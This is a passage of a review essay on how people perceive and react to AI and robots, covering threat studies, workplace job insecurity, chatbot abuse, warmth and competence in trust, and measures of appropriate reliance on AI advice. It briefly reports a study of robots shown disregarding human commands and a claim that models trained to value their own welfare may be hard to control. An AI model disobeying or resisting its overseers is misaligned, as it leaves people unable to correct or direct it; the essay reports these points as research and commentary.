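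This is evidence against the idea that people resent machines simply for outperforming them. Yogeeswaran and colleagues suggest that people see an obvious machine as too different to be a competitor, which resembles the argument that envy requires similarity. But the study measured neither envy nor warmth. The android may have seemed colder or more repellent than NAO, and the researchers acknowledge that two robots can't differ in human likeness alone. Every group also heard that the robots were capable, so the experiment compared superior robots with ordinarily capable ones, not with incompetent ones.

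The effect was also small, with the combination of appearance and ability explaining about 2% of the variation in each rating. Participants watched a video about robots they would probably never meet, and the researchers note that people can get used to an android after a few encounters.

Other research supports the role of appearance. In two studies by Paladino, Jetten and a colleague, people expected androids to do the most damage to humans, followed by less human-like robots and then mechanical ones. In the first study, the robots' looks mattered, but the amount of mind participants attributed to them did not. In the second, participants' sense that androids blur the distinction between people and robots accounted for the damage they expected. These results may not apply to a text-based chatbot, which has no face or body. Some people might find fluent conversation as threatening to human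 distinctiveness as a humanlike appearance, but neither study tested that.

### Robots that can disobey

In *Can we control it?*, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017) showed Americans videos that presented the same sort of robots either as autonomous and able to disregard human commands, or as able only to follow commands. Watching the autonomous robots made people see robots in general as a greater threat to jobs, safety and human identity. It also increased negative attitudes toward robots and opposition to robotics research.

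Both kinds of threat helped explain the negative attitudes and the opposition to research, and realistic threat was often the stronger. But people who already dislike robots may rate them as more threatening, so the link could run in both directions.

McKee and colleagues' participants thought a system was more competent when it could act without a prompt. Złotowski and colleagues' robots could also refuse orders. A thermostat that turns on the heating by itself is convenient, but one that ignores its owner's attempt to turn it off is faulty or dangerous. Because Złotowski and colleagues' experiment combined acting unprompted with refusing orders, people may have objected only to the disobedience.

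Autonomy can also make people feel torn. *Robocalypse?* describes an experiment in which 163 German university students read about a robot called VIVA that had either high or low autonomy. They felt more conflicted about the autonomous version, although they did not report more conflicting thoughts and feelings about it. The effect was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for other factors. A negative score on an attitude scale may therefore come from someone who dislikes robots or someone who finds them both useful and worrying.

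### Job insecurity and rudeness to coworkers

The best evidence that robots affect behavior at work comes from *The Rise of Robots Increases Job Insecurity and Maladaptive Workplace Behaviors* (Yam, Tang and colleagues, 2022). The researchers first compared 185 American metropolitan areas and found that people searched for recruitment sites such as LinkedIn and Indeed more often where industry used more robots. Robot numbers had little or no connection with unemployment, so the searches may reflect worry more than job losses. The searches are only a rough measure of insecurity, because people also look for jobs when they are bored or ambitious.

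An experiment in Singapore isolated the worry about jobs better. In it, 343 working parents of university students each read one of three articles. Those who read about the role of robots in business reported more job insecurity (3.64 on a five-point scale) than those who read about something unrelated or about advanced robots with no mention of business (both 3.12). When participants then chose which of five online services interested them most, 36 people in the first group picked a careers service, compared with 19 in each of the other groups.

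The second group learned that robots were advanced but felt no less secure than people who had read nothing about them. A machine's capability doesn't seem to worry people unless they also think about it competing for work. This fits the stereotype content model's emphasis on competition, although the study measured insecurity rather than envy or hostility.

To study behavior, Yam and colleagues surveyed 118 engineers at an Indian car manufacturer three times a day for ten working days. At midday the engineers reported how much they had worked with robots and how insecure they felt about their jobs. At the end of the day they reported whether they had been uncivil to coworkers, for example by putting someone down.

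Engineers felt more insecure on days when they used robots more (0.22 points per point of robot use), and they were ruder on days when they felt more insecure (0.20 points of incivility per point of insecurity). Multiplying the two gives an indirect increase in incivility of about 0.04 points for each extra point of robot use.

But robot use was also directly linked to less incivility (−0.11). Adding the two links together suggests that engineers were slightly more civil overall on days when they used robots more. Yam and colleagues suggest that robots may help people do their jobs and so leave them less worn out, and the engineers did rate their own performance higher on those days. The insecurity that accompanies robots may make workplaces ruder, but something else about working with them has the opposite effect, so the study does not show that robots increase rudeness overall.

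The engineers' reported hostility was toward coworkers, not toward the robots or the company that sold them. Yam and colleagues reason that people who fear for their jobs may undermine coworkers because they are competing for the remaining jobs or want to regain a sense of control. Neither motive requires resenting the robots. The surveys didn't ask how the engineers treated the robots, so they can't show whether the engineers were hostile to them too.

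In a final experiment with 400 employees, writing a few sentences about a value important to them reduced the insecurity they felt after reading about robots, from 4.24 to 3.31. The researchers did not test whether the exercise made people more civil. All the main studies concerned physical robots, but Yam and colleagues report that people in pilot studies generally found algorithms less threatening. Those studies predate ChatGPT, so office workers today might answer differently.

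Personality affects these reactions. Wang, Kim and Kim found that employees who tend to see human qualities in machines felt more insecure when robots were present. Terry College of Business' *Are robots wrecking the workplace?* describes research by Pok Man Tang, one of Yam's co-authors, in which conscientious employees reacted worst to AI. Tang attributes this to AI being good at the same orderly, detailed work as they are, which makes their role seem smaller. A threat to a skill that people are proud of could also make them envious, but the burnout and worse performance that Tang measured could result from either envy or discouragement.

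### Hostility toward other groups

Gray and colleagues review studies finding that exposure to automation increased negative feelings toward immigrants and that people at greater risk of losing their jobs to automation were more opposed to immigration. A worker may blame immigrants because they seem to pose the same threat to wages, or because politicians offer policies against immigration but not against robots.

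Other studies found the reverse. People who were more anxious about robot workers were less anxious about human groups other than their own, and reminding people of robots reduced their prejudice. In an economic simulation, the presence of robots also reduced racial discrimination in wages. Gray and colleagues suggest that robots can make people think of themselves as humans first and as members of a race or religion second. This is a guess, but whether machines divide or unite people may depend on whether the other group also seems to be competing for the same jobs.

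A third reaction, a stronger desire for clear social rankings, has no obvious target. *As robots threaten our jobs and identity, people seek comfort* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in which highly capable robots reduced people's sense of control over their lives, which in turn increased their desire for such rankings. People who react this way may become more attached to hierarchy without becoming hostile to robots. A survey with questions only about AI would miss both this reaction and the displacement onto immigrants.

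### Dividing money with a machine

*Comparing discriminatory behavior against AI and humans* (Zhuang, Deschrijver and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people who say they distrust AI treat it worse than they treat a person. In the experiment, 500 Americans saw a cloud of dots for a second and a half and guessed whether there were more or fewer than a given number. They then divided points between the possibility that another agent had made the same guess and the possibility that it had made the opposite one. The points would supposedly become money for the agent. Half the participants believed the agent was a person, and the other half believed it was an AI.

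The researchers scored each set of choices from −12 to 12, with positive scores meaning that the participant favored an agent that agreed with them. Participants favored agreeing agents to nearly the same extent whether the agents were human or AI (estimated difference 0.05 points, 95% interval −0.52 to 0.61). In the AI group, neither trust in AI nor attitudes toward it had a detectable connection with how participants divided the points.

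Zhuang and colleagues had predicted more discrimination against AI, so their result is a reason to be careful about inferring behavior from attitudes. But the scores measure how much people punished disagreement, not whether they gave less to AI overall, so someone could be equally stingy toward every AI and still score zero. Participants also lost nothing by being generous, had no reason to see the agent as a rival, and weren't told what an AI would do with money. The experiment is good evidence that the label "AI" doesn't by itself make people punish disagreement more, but it didn't test how people treat an AI that threatens them.

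Results are more mixed in games with more at stake. Zhuang and colleagues cite studies in which people repaid cooperation from robots much as they would from people, and offered about half the money to both human and virtual opponents. In another game, participants came to trust robots more than people as play continued. But in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, machines were better than people at getting their partners to cooperate only by a smaller margin once participants learned that the partner was a machine. Some people evidently cooperate less with a partner because it is a machine. They may dislike it or feel no obligation to a partner that can't enjoy the money.

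People can also withdraw support without disliking the machine. Gray and colleagues describe a preliminary study at a Japanese temple in which most visitors liked a robot priest called Mindar, but they donated less to the temple than visitors who heard a human priest. Mindar's visitors may simply have thought that a robot's sermon was worth less.

### Abuse of robots and chatbots

People may abuse machines because they envy them or because they think machines can't suffer. If envy were the cause, people should be most abusive toward machines that seem highly competent. The evidence fits the second explanation somewhat better, but most of it is indirect.

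Yogeeswaran and colleagues cite earlier research in which people vandalized human-like robots less than machine-like ones and treated them less harshly. In their own study, participants found the most human-like robot the most threatening when it outperformed people. The robot people fear most is therefore not necessarily the one they are most likely to attack, perhaps because human likeness increases both fear and sympathy.

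A sign of inner life can also make people less willing to act against a robot. The Next Web's *Study* (2018) describes German research in which people were less likely to turn off a robot if it asked them not to. Turning off a robot is hardly abuse, and participants may have hesitated because they were surprised or thought the request was part of the experiment. But the request gave no information about the robot's competence, so competence is unlikely to explain the difference.

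Abuse could also change how much mind people perceive in the victim. Swiderska and Kuester discuss an experiment in which deliberate harm led people to attribute more mental life to a comatose patient, or even a corpse. Onlookers seem to assume that a deliberate wrong must have a victim who can suffer. An abuser, however, might deny that the victim has a mind in order to feel less guilty. To test whether low perceived mind causes abuse, researchers therefore need to measure perceived mind before the abuse occurs or change it experimentally.

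Some abuse makes little sense unless the abuser treats the machine as a social being. Tang recalls that his former colleagues in investment banking "sometimes even yelled at the AI software" and complained that it wasn't getting along with them. They were hard-working and organized, but the software they used for their jobs constantly confused them. This is only an anecdote, but their most likely motive was frustration with a tool that did not do what they expected. Such frustration is nearly the opposite of envy because it comes from the software's apparent incompetence, or at least its unpredictability.

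In October 2026 Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its Claude models. The ban exempts ordinary frustration, dark creative themes and research, according to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026). TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has called protecting the welfare of models "very dangerous" because he thinks models trained to believe their welfare matters will be very hard to control.

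Anthropic's ban on cruelty to Claude is not evidence that abuse is common or that it has any particular motive. Claude can already end an abusive conversation, but Goa (2026), in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*, points out that nobody has published figures on how often it does so. Such figures would not show why users were abusive, since someone who spends an hour insulting a chatbot might be angry at it, testing its limits, or entertaining friends.

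### Protests and damage

Workers were protesting against machines long before AI. The Luddites smashed and burned factory machinery in the early nineteenth century because they understood that it could replace them. More recently, French supermarket workers have blocked doors and tipped over shopping carts to protest against automation, and truck drivers in Missouri have organized against self-driving trucks. Gray and colleagues attribute such protests to the threat of replacement.

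However, the protesters are usually targeting the employer or the government, because only people can change a contract or pass a law. Tipping over a shopping cart doesn't harm an automated checkout, but it loses the supermarket time and money. Even smashing a machine can be a way to send its owner a message. Because the workers state their demands, these protests are good evidence of realistic threat, but they do little to show that anyone resents the machines themselves.

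Damage by crowds is harder to interpret. In June 2025, during protests in Los Angeles against immigration raids, people set fire to several driverless taxis belonging to Waymo, a sister company of Google. Some of the burned cars had slogans against the immigration authorities painted on them. The people responsible may have hated driverless cars, large technology companies, or the cars' cameras, which could record protesters. They may also have picked the taxis because the cars were expensive, conspicuous and empty.

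The setting resembles that of the looted shops used to illustrate the BIAS map. But the map predicts how the same people will act at different times, and nobody knows whether the people who burned the taxis had ever ridden in one. Crowds have also burned ordinary cars in many riots. Investigators could learn more by comparing attacks on driverless taxis with attacks on ordinary taxis parked nearby, and by asking the people arrested what they meant to do.

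### Use together with hostility

Public opinion about AI appears to resemble the mixture of cooperation and hostility that the BIAS map predicts toward envied groups. In the Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), 50% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. Yet 73% were willing to let AI help them at least a little with everyday activities.

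Those percentages add up to more than 100, so at least 23% of adults must be both mainly concerned about AI and willing to use it. But concern is much milder than hostility, and willingness to use AI a little falls short of regular use. The question was also about the growing use of AI, so the answers cannot separate views of the technology from views of the companies that sell it or the people who misuse it.

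Older surveys cover only job loss, and they too measure worry rather than hostility. Gray and colleagues cite a 2015 American survey and a later survey of workers. In each, about 30% of respondents were worried about machines taking jobs. Someone with this worry might want retraining, a tax on robots or a different employer. In a survey across 16 countries, workers who feared automation more were also more likely to plan further training, which is closer to adapting to automation than to attacking it.

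Several other factors could also explain this mixture of use and concern. People may think that AI is good for them but bad for society. Students may believe that AI damages learning but use it because their classmates do. Employees may use it because their manager insists. None of these explanations requires people to see AI as cold, or even as especially competent.

The map's explanation predicts more specifically that hostility will be greatest among people who see AI as both competent and ill-intentioned. If people are mainly frustrated by errors, hostility should instead be greatest among those who find AI incompetent. If they mainly fear for their jobs, hostility should rise with how replaceable they feel, regardless of what they think of the system's intentions. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by surveying people about how they rate a particular system, how often they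 use it, whether they have a choice about using it, and whom they blame for its effects. They could then survey the same people again after the system had become less useful to them, to see whether they had turned against it.

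## Effects on trust and on the choice of system

In experiments, people preferred AI systems that seemed well-intentioned, even over more capable ones, when the AI's interests might conflict with their own. When the system was plainly there to help, competence increased their trust more than a friendly manner did. In surveys, people who see AI as warmer or more competent also tend to trust it more, but surveys overstate these links, partly because psychologists count trustworthiness as part of warmth.

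### Collecting coins with an AI

The most detailed evidence on preference comes from *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022). The same researchers ran the prisoner's dilemma experiment, in which agents could be generous or selfish but could not differ in skill. This study used Coins, a game that also requires skill.

Two players, each assigned a different color, move around a small grid where coins in those two colors appear at random. A player earns one point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's color, the other player loses two points. A player always gains by grabbing the nearest coin, yet the pair does best if each player leaves the other's coins alone. If both grab everything, their combined score averages zero because, on average, half the coins make someone lose two points.

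The researchers trained the agents by trial and error over 50 million steps of play against copies of themselves. This formula set each agent's goal:

training reward = own points × cos θ + other player's points × sin θ

With the angle θ at 0°, only the agent's own points count, and the agent learned to take every coin. At 45°, both players' points count equally, and the agent learned to avoid the other player's coins. To vary competence, the researchers made some of the trained agents clumsy by replacing each move with a random one with 50% probability. This produced four agents, one for each combination of selfish or considerate and skilled or clumsy.

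In the first experiment, 101 Americans played 12 one-minute rounds, three with each agent, and earned ten cents a point. After each round they rated the agent's warmth and competence, and after every second round they also reported which of the last two agents they preferred. A second experiment with 99 people added two points to every outcome so that nobody could lose points. The third used the same scoring as the second, but each of its 301 participants played with only one randomly chosen agent. After one round they rated the agent, then chose whether to play the next round with it or alone.

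### Impressions and points

The agents' behavior shaped the ratings as intended. On a scale from 0 to 4, considerate agents averaged 2.52 for warmth in the first experiment and selfish ones 0.75. Skilled agents averaged 2.53 for competence and clumsy ones 2.00. Participants therefore saw a much bigger difference in warmth than in competence, which gave warmth an advantage in predicting their preferences.

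McKee and colleagues then tested whether impressions predicted preferences beyond the points that participants had earned. The table shows odds ratios for an increase of one standard deviation in each predictor, with all three in the same analysis. A value above 1 means that people favored the agent more:

| Experiment | Perceived warmth | Perceived competence | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (stated preference) | 3.02 | 0.85 | 2.13 |
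| Second (stated preference) | 5.56 | 0.80 | 1.50 |
| Third (choice to play again) | 2.27 | No detectable effect | 1.47 |

In the third experiment, someone with a 50% chance of playing with the agent again would have about a 69% chance if they saw it as one standard deviation warmer. Warmth and competence ratings together predicted preferences better than points alone did in all three experiments, and better than knowing which agent the person had played with.

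The comparison with points may understate the importance of performance. The screen listed only the three most recent pickups and never showed a running total, so participants had to guess how well they were doing. A visible score might have had a stronger effect.

A player's score is also a rough record of how the agent behaved. A player whose coins the agent kept taking could finish with the same score as one who simply played badly, but only the first has a reason to call the agent cold. The warmth rating may predict preferences so well because it reflects how the agent treated the player in that round. The third experiment assigned agents at random, so it shows that an agent's behavior affected whether people kept playing with it, but the link between their impressions and that choice is still a correlation.

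In the third experiment, participants chose between a familiar agent and no agent. This is more like deciding whether to keep a subscription than choosing between two rival products.

### When competence counts against an agent

In the first two experiments, participants liked an agent slightly less the more competent it seemed, controlling for warmth. McKee and colleagues did not expect this result and left its explanation to later research.

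One likely reason is that skill makes a selfish player more harmful. Participants preferred the clumsy selfish agent to the skilled selfish one, as the stereotype content model would predict. However, the analysis estimated a single effect of competence across all four agents, so it can't show whether skill lowered preference only for the selfish ones. Lost points don't seem to fully explain the effect, because it remained after the researchers adjusted for them. In the imagined poker tournament, too, people trusted an AI less when it had outperformed them.

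Some participants were furious with the selfish agents. One wrote, "I felt anger and hatred towards this green character", and imagined erasing the program. This wish to actively harm an AI is relevant to the question of envy, but the anger seems to have been about unfairness, because the player complained that they and the agent could both have gained by collecting their own colors.

The considerate agents made some people feel guilty. One participant admitted stealing coins from an agent "because it was easy" and felt bad about it. People may both prefer a warm agent and take advantage of it.

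### Whose side a product is on

Coins players could learn an agent's intentions by watching it, but people choosing a product often have only a description. Gilad, Amir and Levontin (2021) studied such choices in *The Effects of Warmth and Competence Perceptions on Users' Choice of an AI System*. When one system was high in warmth and the other high in competence, more participants preferred the warm one, even when it was obviously less competent.

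The researchers defined a system's warmth in these studies by who mainly benefits from it, not by its manner. A navigation app, for example, is warm if it gives priority to showing drivers the best-known route, and cold if it gives priority to collecting data about new routes. According to *Winning Warmth in AI Systems*, Technion's account of the research, the studies had more than 1,600 participants in all and covered "faceless" systems such as search engines and navigation apps.

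In one choice, participants picked between two systems that recommended car insurance. The warm system was "developed to help people like them" and had learned from 1,000 insurance plans. The cold system was meant to help insurance agents make better offers, and used a state-of-the-art neural network trained on a million plans. Most participants chose the warm system.

Technion describes this as a willingness to sacrifice competence for warmth, but participants may not have seen it as a sacrifice. A program that is very good at helping insurance agents could leave a customer worse off than a mediocre one that helps customers, so a customer could sensibly choose the weaker program in the hope of a better deal. Participants may also have thought that 1,000 plans was plenty, since judging the size of a training set takes more expertise than recognizing a salesman's motive.

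Gilad and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that people care whose interests a system serves. They changed what the stereotype content model calls the covariation of interests, which is supposed to cause perceived warmth. Their result does not suggest that customers will choose a less capable chatbot because it uses more emojis. Companies rarely announce that a product works for somebody other than the customer, so buyers usually know less about whose interests it serves than these participants did.

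### Manner and trust in language models

Experiments that change a chatbot's tone find a much smaller role for warmth. When Kadambi and colleagues instructed Gemini to show different levels of warmth and competence, participants also rated how much they trusted it and how useful, frustrating and close to them it seemed. Going from the minimal to the maximal instruction changed the averages on the seven-point scales as follows:

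| Instruction changed | Trust | Usefulness | Frustration | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +0.60 | +0.53 | −0.74 | +0.76 |
| Competence | +2.31 | +3.02 | −2.16 | +0.41 |

Competence had nearly four times the effect of warmth on trust, while warmth had more effect on how close people felt to the chatbot. The instructions were randomized, so these effects don't depend on correlating one rating with another. But most of the gain in trust (1.97 points) came from replacing the deliberately inept version with the medium one, so the competence effect mainly shows that people don't trust a chatbot that gives nonsensical answers.

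Similarly, people trusted the moderately warm version 0.54 points more than the cold one, but further warmth had no detectable effect. This helps explain the result of *Personalized to Persuade*, in which 407 people in Britain questioned an assistant about a fictional flood barrier. They already found the neutral version fairly warm, and a friendlier style changed neither their trust in its competence nor their emotional trust, which is roughly how secure they felt relying on it. Frequent chatbot users had more of both kinds of trust, whichever version they used.

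In the second group in Kadambi and colleagues' experiment, instructing the chatbot to share the user's feelings, which had made it seem warmer, had no detectable effect on trust. Instructing it to understand the user's state of mind, which had made it seem more competent, raised trust by about half a point.

A chatbot that appears to share feelings may lead people to think it has them. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, distinguish the belief that a model can experience things, such as emotions, from the belief that it is intelligent. The distinction matters because a user could think that a model has feelings and still doubt its arithmetic. Colombatto and colleagues also note that earlier research gives only some support for a link between seeing a system as human-like and trusting it.

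### Working with an AI teammate

Research on human teams has found that people would rather work with a "lovable fool" than a "competent jerk". In *Social perception in Human-AI teams*, Harris-Watson, Larson and colleagues (2023) examined whether the same is true of AI teammates. They cite earlier experiments in which warmth and competence both increased trust, including one on robots by Christoforakos and others and one on computers by Kulms and Kopp.

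In their first study, 536 American graduates thought of a team they had worked in and watched a video of an AI that might join it. The eight possible teammates included IBM's Watson, the robot Pepper and two robots from the film *Interstellar*. In the second study, 185 people worked in teams of two or three during a three-hour video call, solving problems and thinking of creative ideas. Partway through, a virtual teammate called Vero joined them. A hidden person controlled Vero, and the researchers excluded anyone who suspected this.

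Participants rated the AI's warmth and competence and answered questions about three kinds of receptivity. The table shows how strongly each impression was associated with each kind when the analysis included both:

| Outcome | Warmth (video) | Competence (video) | Warmth (real team) | Competence (real team) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing how the team works | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Recognizing the AI's expertise | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.62 |
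| Accepting it as a teammate | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.61 |

Harris-Watson and colleagues suggest that people may prefer AI teammates that are competent but cold ("competent jerks"). They also suggest that warmth may matter more when people imagine an AI teammate than when they work with one, since warmth was less strongly linked to acceptance in the real teams.

The wording of the questions could have produced much of this pattern. The researchers measured whether people recognized the AI's expertise by asking whether it was "surely an expert" in the team's tasks, which is hard to distinguish from asking whether it was competent. The acceptance questions also changed between the studies. In the first, the researchers asked whether the AI would be a good teammate and enjoyable to work with. In the second, they asked about enjoyment but also about confidence in each teammate's ability to complete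 tasks. Competence may have become more important to acceptance partly because the second study's measure of acceptance included a question about competence.

The real teams could have provided better evidence of cause and effect, because the researchers gave Vero different scripts. Phrases about the task raised its competence rating from 3.50 to 4.14, and phrases about teamwork raised its warmth rating from 2.75 to 3.01. Comparing acceptance between the scripts would have shown how each kind of phrase affected it. Harris-Watson and colleagues instead related participants' ratings to one another, and they accept that this cannot establish causation.

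### A national survey in China

*Warmth, Competence, and the Determinants of Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey, of 2,187 Chinese adults under 61 in the fall of 2023. The survey measured trust in AI in general and 19 things that might affect it, such as familiarity with AI, its perceived benefits and the opinions of other people. Warmth had the highest correlation with trust (0.63), slightly ahead of competence (0.60). Those two accounted for 47% of the variation in trust, and all 19 together accounted for 57%.

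Warmth and competence also correlated with each other (0.58), so much of that 47% can't be attributed to either one alone. The published correlations imply that warmth explains about 12 percentage points beyond competence, competence explains about 8 beyond warmth, and the remaining 27 or so are shared. An analysis that included only one of them would attribute the shared part to it as well.

The link between competence and trust was slightly stronger among people who saw AI as warm, which fits the idea that people welcome ability more in a friend. Li and colleagues also found that people who trusted AI more were more willing to share private data with it (a correlation of 0.60) and more supportive of its use in hiring, firing and monitoring employees (0.47). Participants reported what they would do or accept, and the researchers recommend studying actual behavior next.

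### Why these correlations overstate the effects

When people rate AI's warmth and their trust in it at the same time, the two ratings will correlate even if neither affects the other, because people who are enthusiastic about AI tend to rate it highly on everything. If general enthusiasm accounts for half the variation in each rating and unrelated causes account for the other half, the ratings will correlate at 0.5, although making AI seem warmer would not increase trust.

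Li and colleagues checked for this bias with a common test that looks for a single factor behind all the answers. The largest factor accounted for 28.9% of the variation, below the usual threshold of 50%, so they concluded that bias was unlikely. But the test detects only a bias large enough to dominate the whole questionnaire, and a smaller one could still inflate every correlation.

Trust can also lead people to see a system as well-intentioned. A person who already trusts a system, perhaps because it has worked well for years, may conclude that its makers mean well. *Personalized to Persuade* measured trust only after participants had made their decision, when those who had just taken the assistant's side had a motive to say they trusted it. The paper therefore does not treat trust as the reason for the decision.

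Even with perfect timing, the standard warmth scale would overlap with trust. On this scale, which Harris-Watson and colleagues used in their video study, people judge whether the AI is friendly, well-intentioned, trustworthy, warm, good-natured and sincere. If a researcher uses the scale to predict trust, one of the six questions is almost the same as the outcome. Even if all six answers were unrelated, the total would still correlate at about 0.41 with the "trustworthy" answer because it includes that answer.

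Deleting the word would not fully solve the problem, because the two concepts overlap. Li and colleagues define warmth as the perceived intention to promote a person's interests, and adopt a definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals. Someone who believes that an agent intends to promote their interests already has much of the basis for believing that it will help achieve their goals. The finding that warmth predicts trust is therefore partly a result of how the two terms are defined.

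Researchers can reduce the circularity by asking about friendliness and honesty separately, since only honesty is close to trust in meaning. They can also randomize something that should affect warmth and then observe what people do. The third Coins experiment did this, and its outcome, whether participants played with the agent again, does not depend on how trust is defined.

### Task and stakes

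Conflict of interest explains much of the disagreement between these studies. A Coins opponent could take the player's money, and the insurance program might have served the seller, so intentions mattered most. The main risk was incompetence in the teammate study, where nobody had reason to think that Vero was working against them, and in the Gemini study, where the chatbot had no conflict of interest when answering questions about biology.

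Whether warmth or competence matters more also depends on the task. In the card game with two robots, people were more willing to play again with a friendly robot that played badly than with an unfriendly one that played well, perhaps because friendly company is a large part of what people want from a game. By contrast, Harris-Watson and colleagues review research in which competence affected people's intention to use a personal assistant more than warmth did.

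How closely people have to work together may also matter. In a study of human pairs from the same review, likability mattered more to people's willingness to work together when their tasks depended on each other, and competence mattered more when they did not. An AI that negotiates alongside someone all day might therefore need more warmth than one that checks a spreadsheet overnight. But in Kadambi and colleagues' experiment, whether people discussed personal or factual topics made no detectable difference to trust.

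There is much less evidence about stakes. Participants in the first Coins experiment earned an average bonus of $7.43, which is more than most studies offer but far less than what someone could lose from a bad insurance policy or a wrong diagnosis. The studies also differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of stakes.

Higher stakes should make people care more about both warmth and competence, because bad intentions and incompetence can do more harm. Which quality matters more probably depends on what could go wrong. When a hospital uses AI to read a scan, the patient has most to fear from a mistake. If an insurer uses the same AI to look for reasons to refuse a claim, the patient has more to fear from what the AI is being used for, and greater accuracy may not be reassuring.

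*When does the "assistant" heuristic work?* (Yanit, 2025) describes how companies give AI agents low-status job titles such as "assistant" to make people more willing to use them. In the stereotype content model, low status also lowers perceived competence, so this marketing could be counterproductive in some cases. The lower perceived competence may matter little for a program that sets kitchen timers, but more for one that checks drug doses.

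## When reliance matches the system's accuracy

People benefit from relying more on an AI only if most of the extra advice they follow is right. A warm tone has had little or no detectable effect on how often people follow a chatbot's advice overall, but in one experiment it made them more likely to accept wrong answers. Remedies such as stating uncertainty can reduce over-reliance, but many change how much advice people follow more than how well people tell right advice from wrong.

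### Why more trust is not always better

John Lee and Katrina See, who studied how people use automation, argued in 2004 that designers should aim for appropriate reliance. Their examples of inappropriate reliance, misuse and disuse, correspond roughly to over-reliance, which means following wrong advice, and under-reliance, which means rejecting right advice. A doctor who correctly suspects cancer but drops the diagnosis because a program reports no cancer has over-relied on it. A doctor who ignores the program's correct warning and misses a tumor has under-relied on it.

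Much research has treated more reliance on advice as the goal. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) suggest that this goal made sense when researchers assumed the advice was perfect, as it can be in arithmetic. The goal also suited advisers whose interests differed from their clients'. A financial adviser who earns a bonus for selling certain products does not want clients to get better at telling good advice from bad.

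The right amount of reliance also depends on whether the user can spot the errors. Suppose a program is right 99% of the time and its user only 50%. If nothing distinguishes the program's wrong answers from its right ones, the user should always follow it. But if the errors have a pattern, such as a translation program's weakness with legal terms, a user who knows the pattern can do better by deciding case by case whether to follow the program.

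What people say about relying on a system also predicts their behavior only roughly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's answers about relying on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations, which means the answers accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behavior.

### Measuring both kinds of mistake

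The simplest behavioral measure is how often a person's answer matches the AI's. But the person might have given the same answer without any advice. Schemmer and colleagues therefore recommend asking people to decide, showing them the advice, and then letting them decide again. They set aside the cases in which the AI agrees with the person's first answer, because these can't show which of the two the person relied on. The remaining cases provide two measures:

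relative AI reliance = switches to right advice ÷ cases where the person starts wrong and the AI is right

relative self-reliance = refusals of wrong advice ÷ cases where the person starts right and the AI is wrong

Someone with perfect judgment would score 100% on both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Someone who always follows the AI would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who always ignores it would score the reverse. A single reliance score cannot distinguish good judgment from a general willingness to follow advice.

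Researchers do not yet agree on what to call these outcomes. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) compares measures that use different terms for switching from a wrong initial answer to correct advice: "appropriate reliance", "correct AI reliance", and "beneficial over-reliance". A finding that an AI feature increased over-reliance might therefore mean that people corrected their mistakes.

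### A worked example

An invented example shows how reliance can rise without any gain in accuracy. Suppose a person answers 100 yes-or-no questions, sees an AI's answer to each, and then gives a final answer. The AI gives the same answers in a neutral tone and in a warm one, and the person changes an answer only when the AI disagrees with it:

| First answer and advice | Cases | Right in the end, neutral tone | Right in the end, warm tone |
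|---|---|---|---|
| Person wrong, AI right | 40 | 30 | 34 |
| Person right, AI wrong | 20 | 8 | 4 |
| Both right | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 68 | 68 |

The person and the AI disagree in 60 cases. With the neutral tone, the person follows the AI in 42 of them, rightly in 30 and wrongly in 12. With the warm tone, the person follows it in 50 cases, rightly in 34 and wrongly in 16. Relative AI reliance rises from 75% to 85%, while relative self-reliance falls from 40% to 20%. The four extra corrections and the four extra mistakes cancel out, so the person still gets 68 answers right.

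The warm tone would appear to work in an experiment that measured only how often people followed the AI, and to do nothing in one that measured only accuracy. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* argues that research on AI advice often conflates how much people rely on a system with how good their decisions are.

The result depends on how often the AI is right when the two disagree. The warm tone adds 10 percentage points to the person's chance of accepting right advice and 20 points to the chance of accepting wrong advice, so it changes the number of right answers by:

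0.10 × cases where only the AI is right − 0.20 × cases where only the person is right

If only the AI were right in 50 cases and only the person in 10, the warm tone would add three right answers. With 30 cases of each, it would result in three fewer. A warm tone could therefore help or harm users, depending on how accurate the system is.

Experiments have found this kind of trade-off, though with explanations rather than tone. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that only listed the features behind the AI's answer, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. Both effects could be tiny, large or in between. The 95% confidence interval for the fall in self-reliance ran from 1.0% to 24.6%.

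### Too much reliance or poor judgment

In the worked example, the person gets 50 answers right alone and 68 with the AI's help. The AI is right in 70 cases, so the person would do slightly better by always following it, which suggests under-reliance. Yet most of the person's avoidable mistakes come from accepting wrong advice (12 of 22 with the neutral tone and 16 of 22 with the warm one), which suggests over-reliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that researchers have run into this contradiction in real data.

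Their solution starts from the reliance level, which is the share of disagreements in which a person follows the AI. They compare it with the level an ideally rational person would choose given the same information. A person over-relies if their level is higher than this and under-relies if it is lower. Because the comparison is about the person's overall habit, one unlucky decision to follow wrong advice does not by itself count as over-reliance.

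People can also follow the right amount of advice but choose the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues separate these problems by comparing four scores:

- The baseline is the better of two simple policies, always following the AI or never following it. In the example it is 70.
- The benchmark is the best score that a rational person could achieve by judging each case. If every error left a clue, it would be 90, because only the 10 cases where both are wrong would be beyond rescue.
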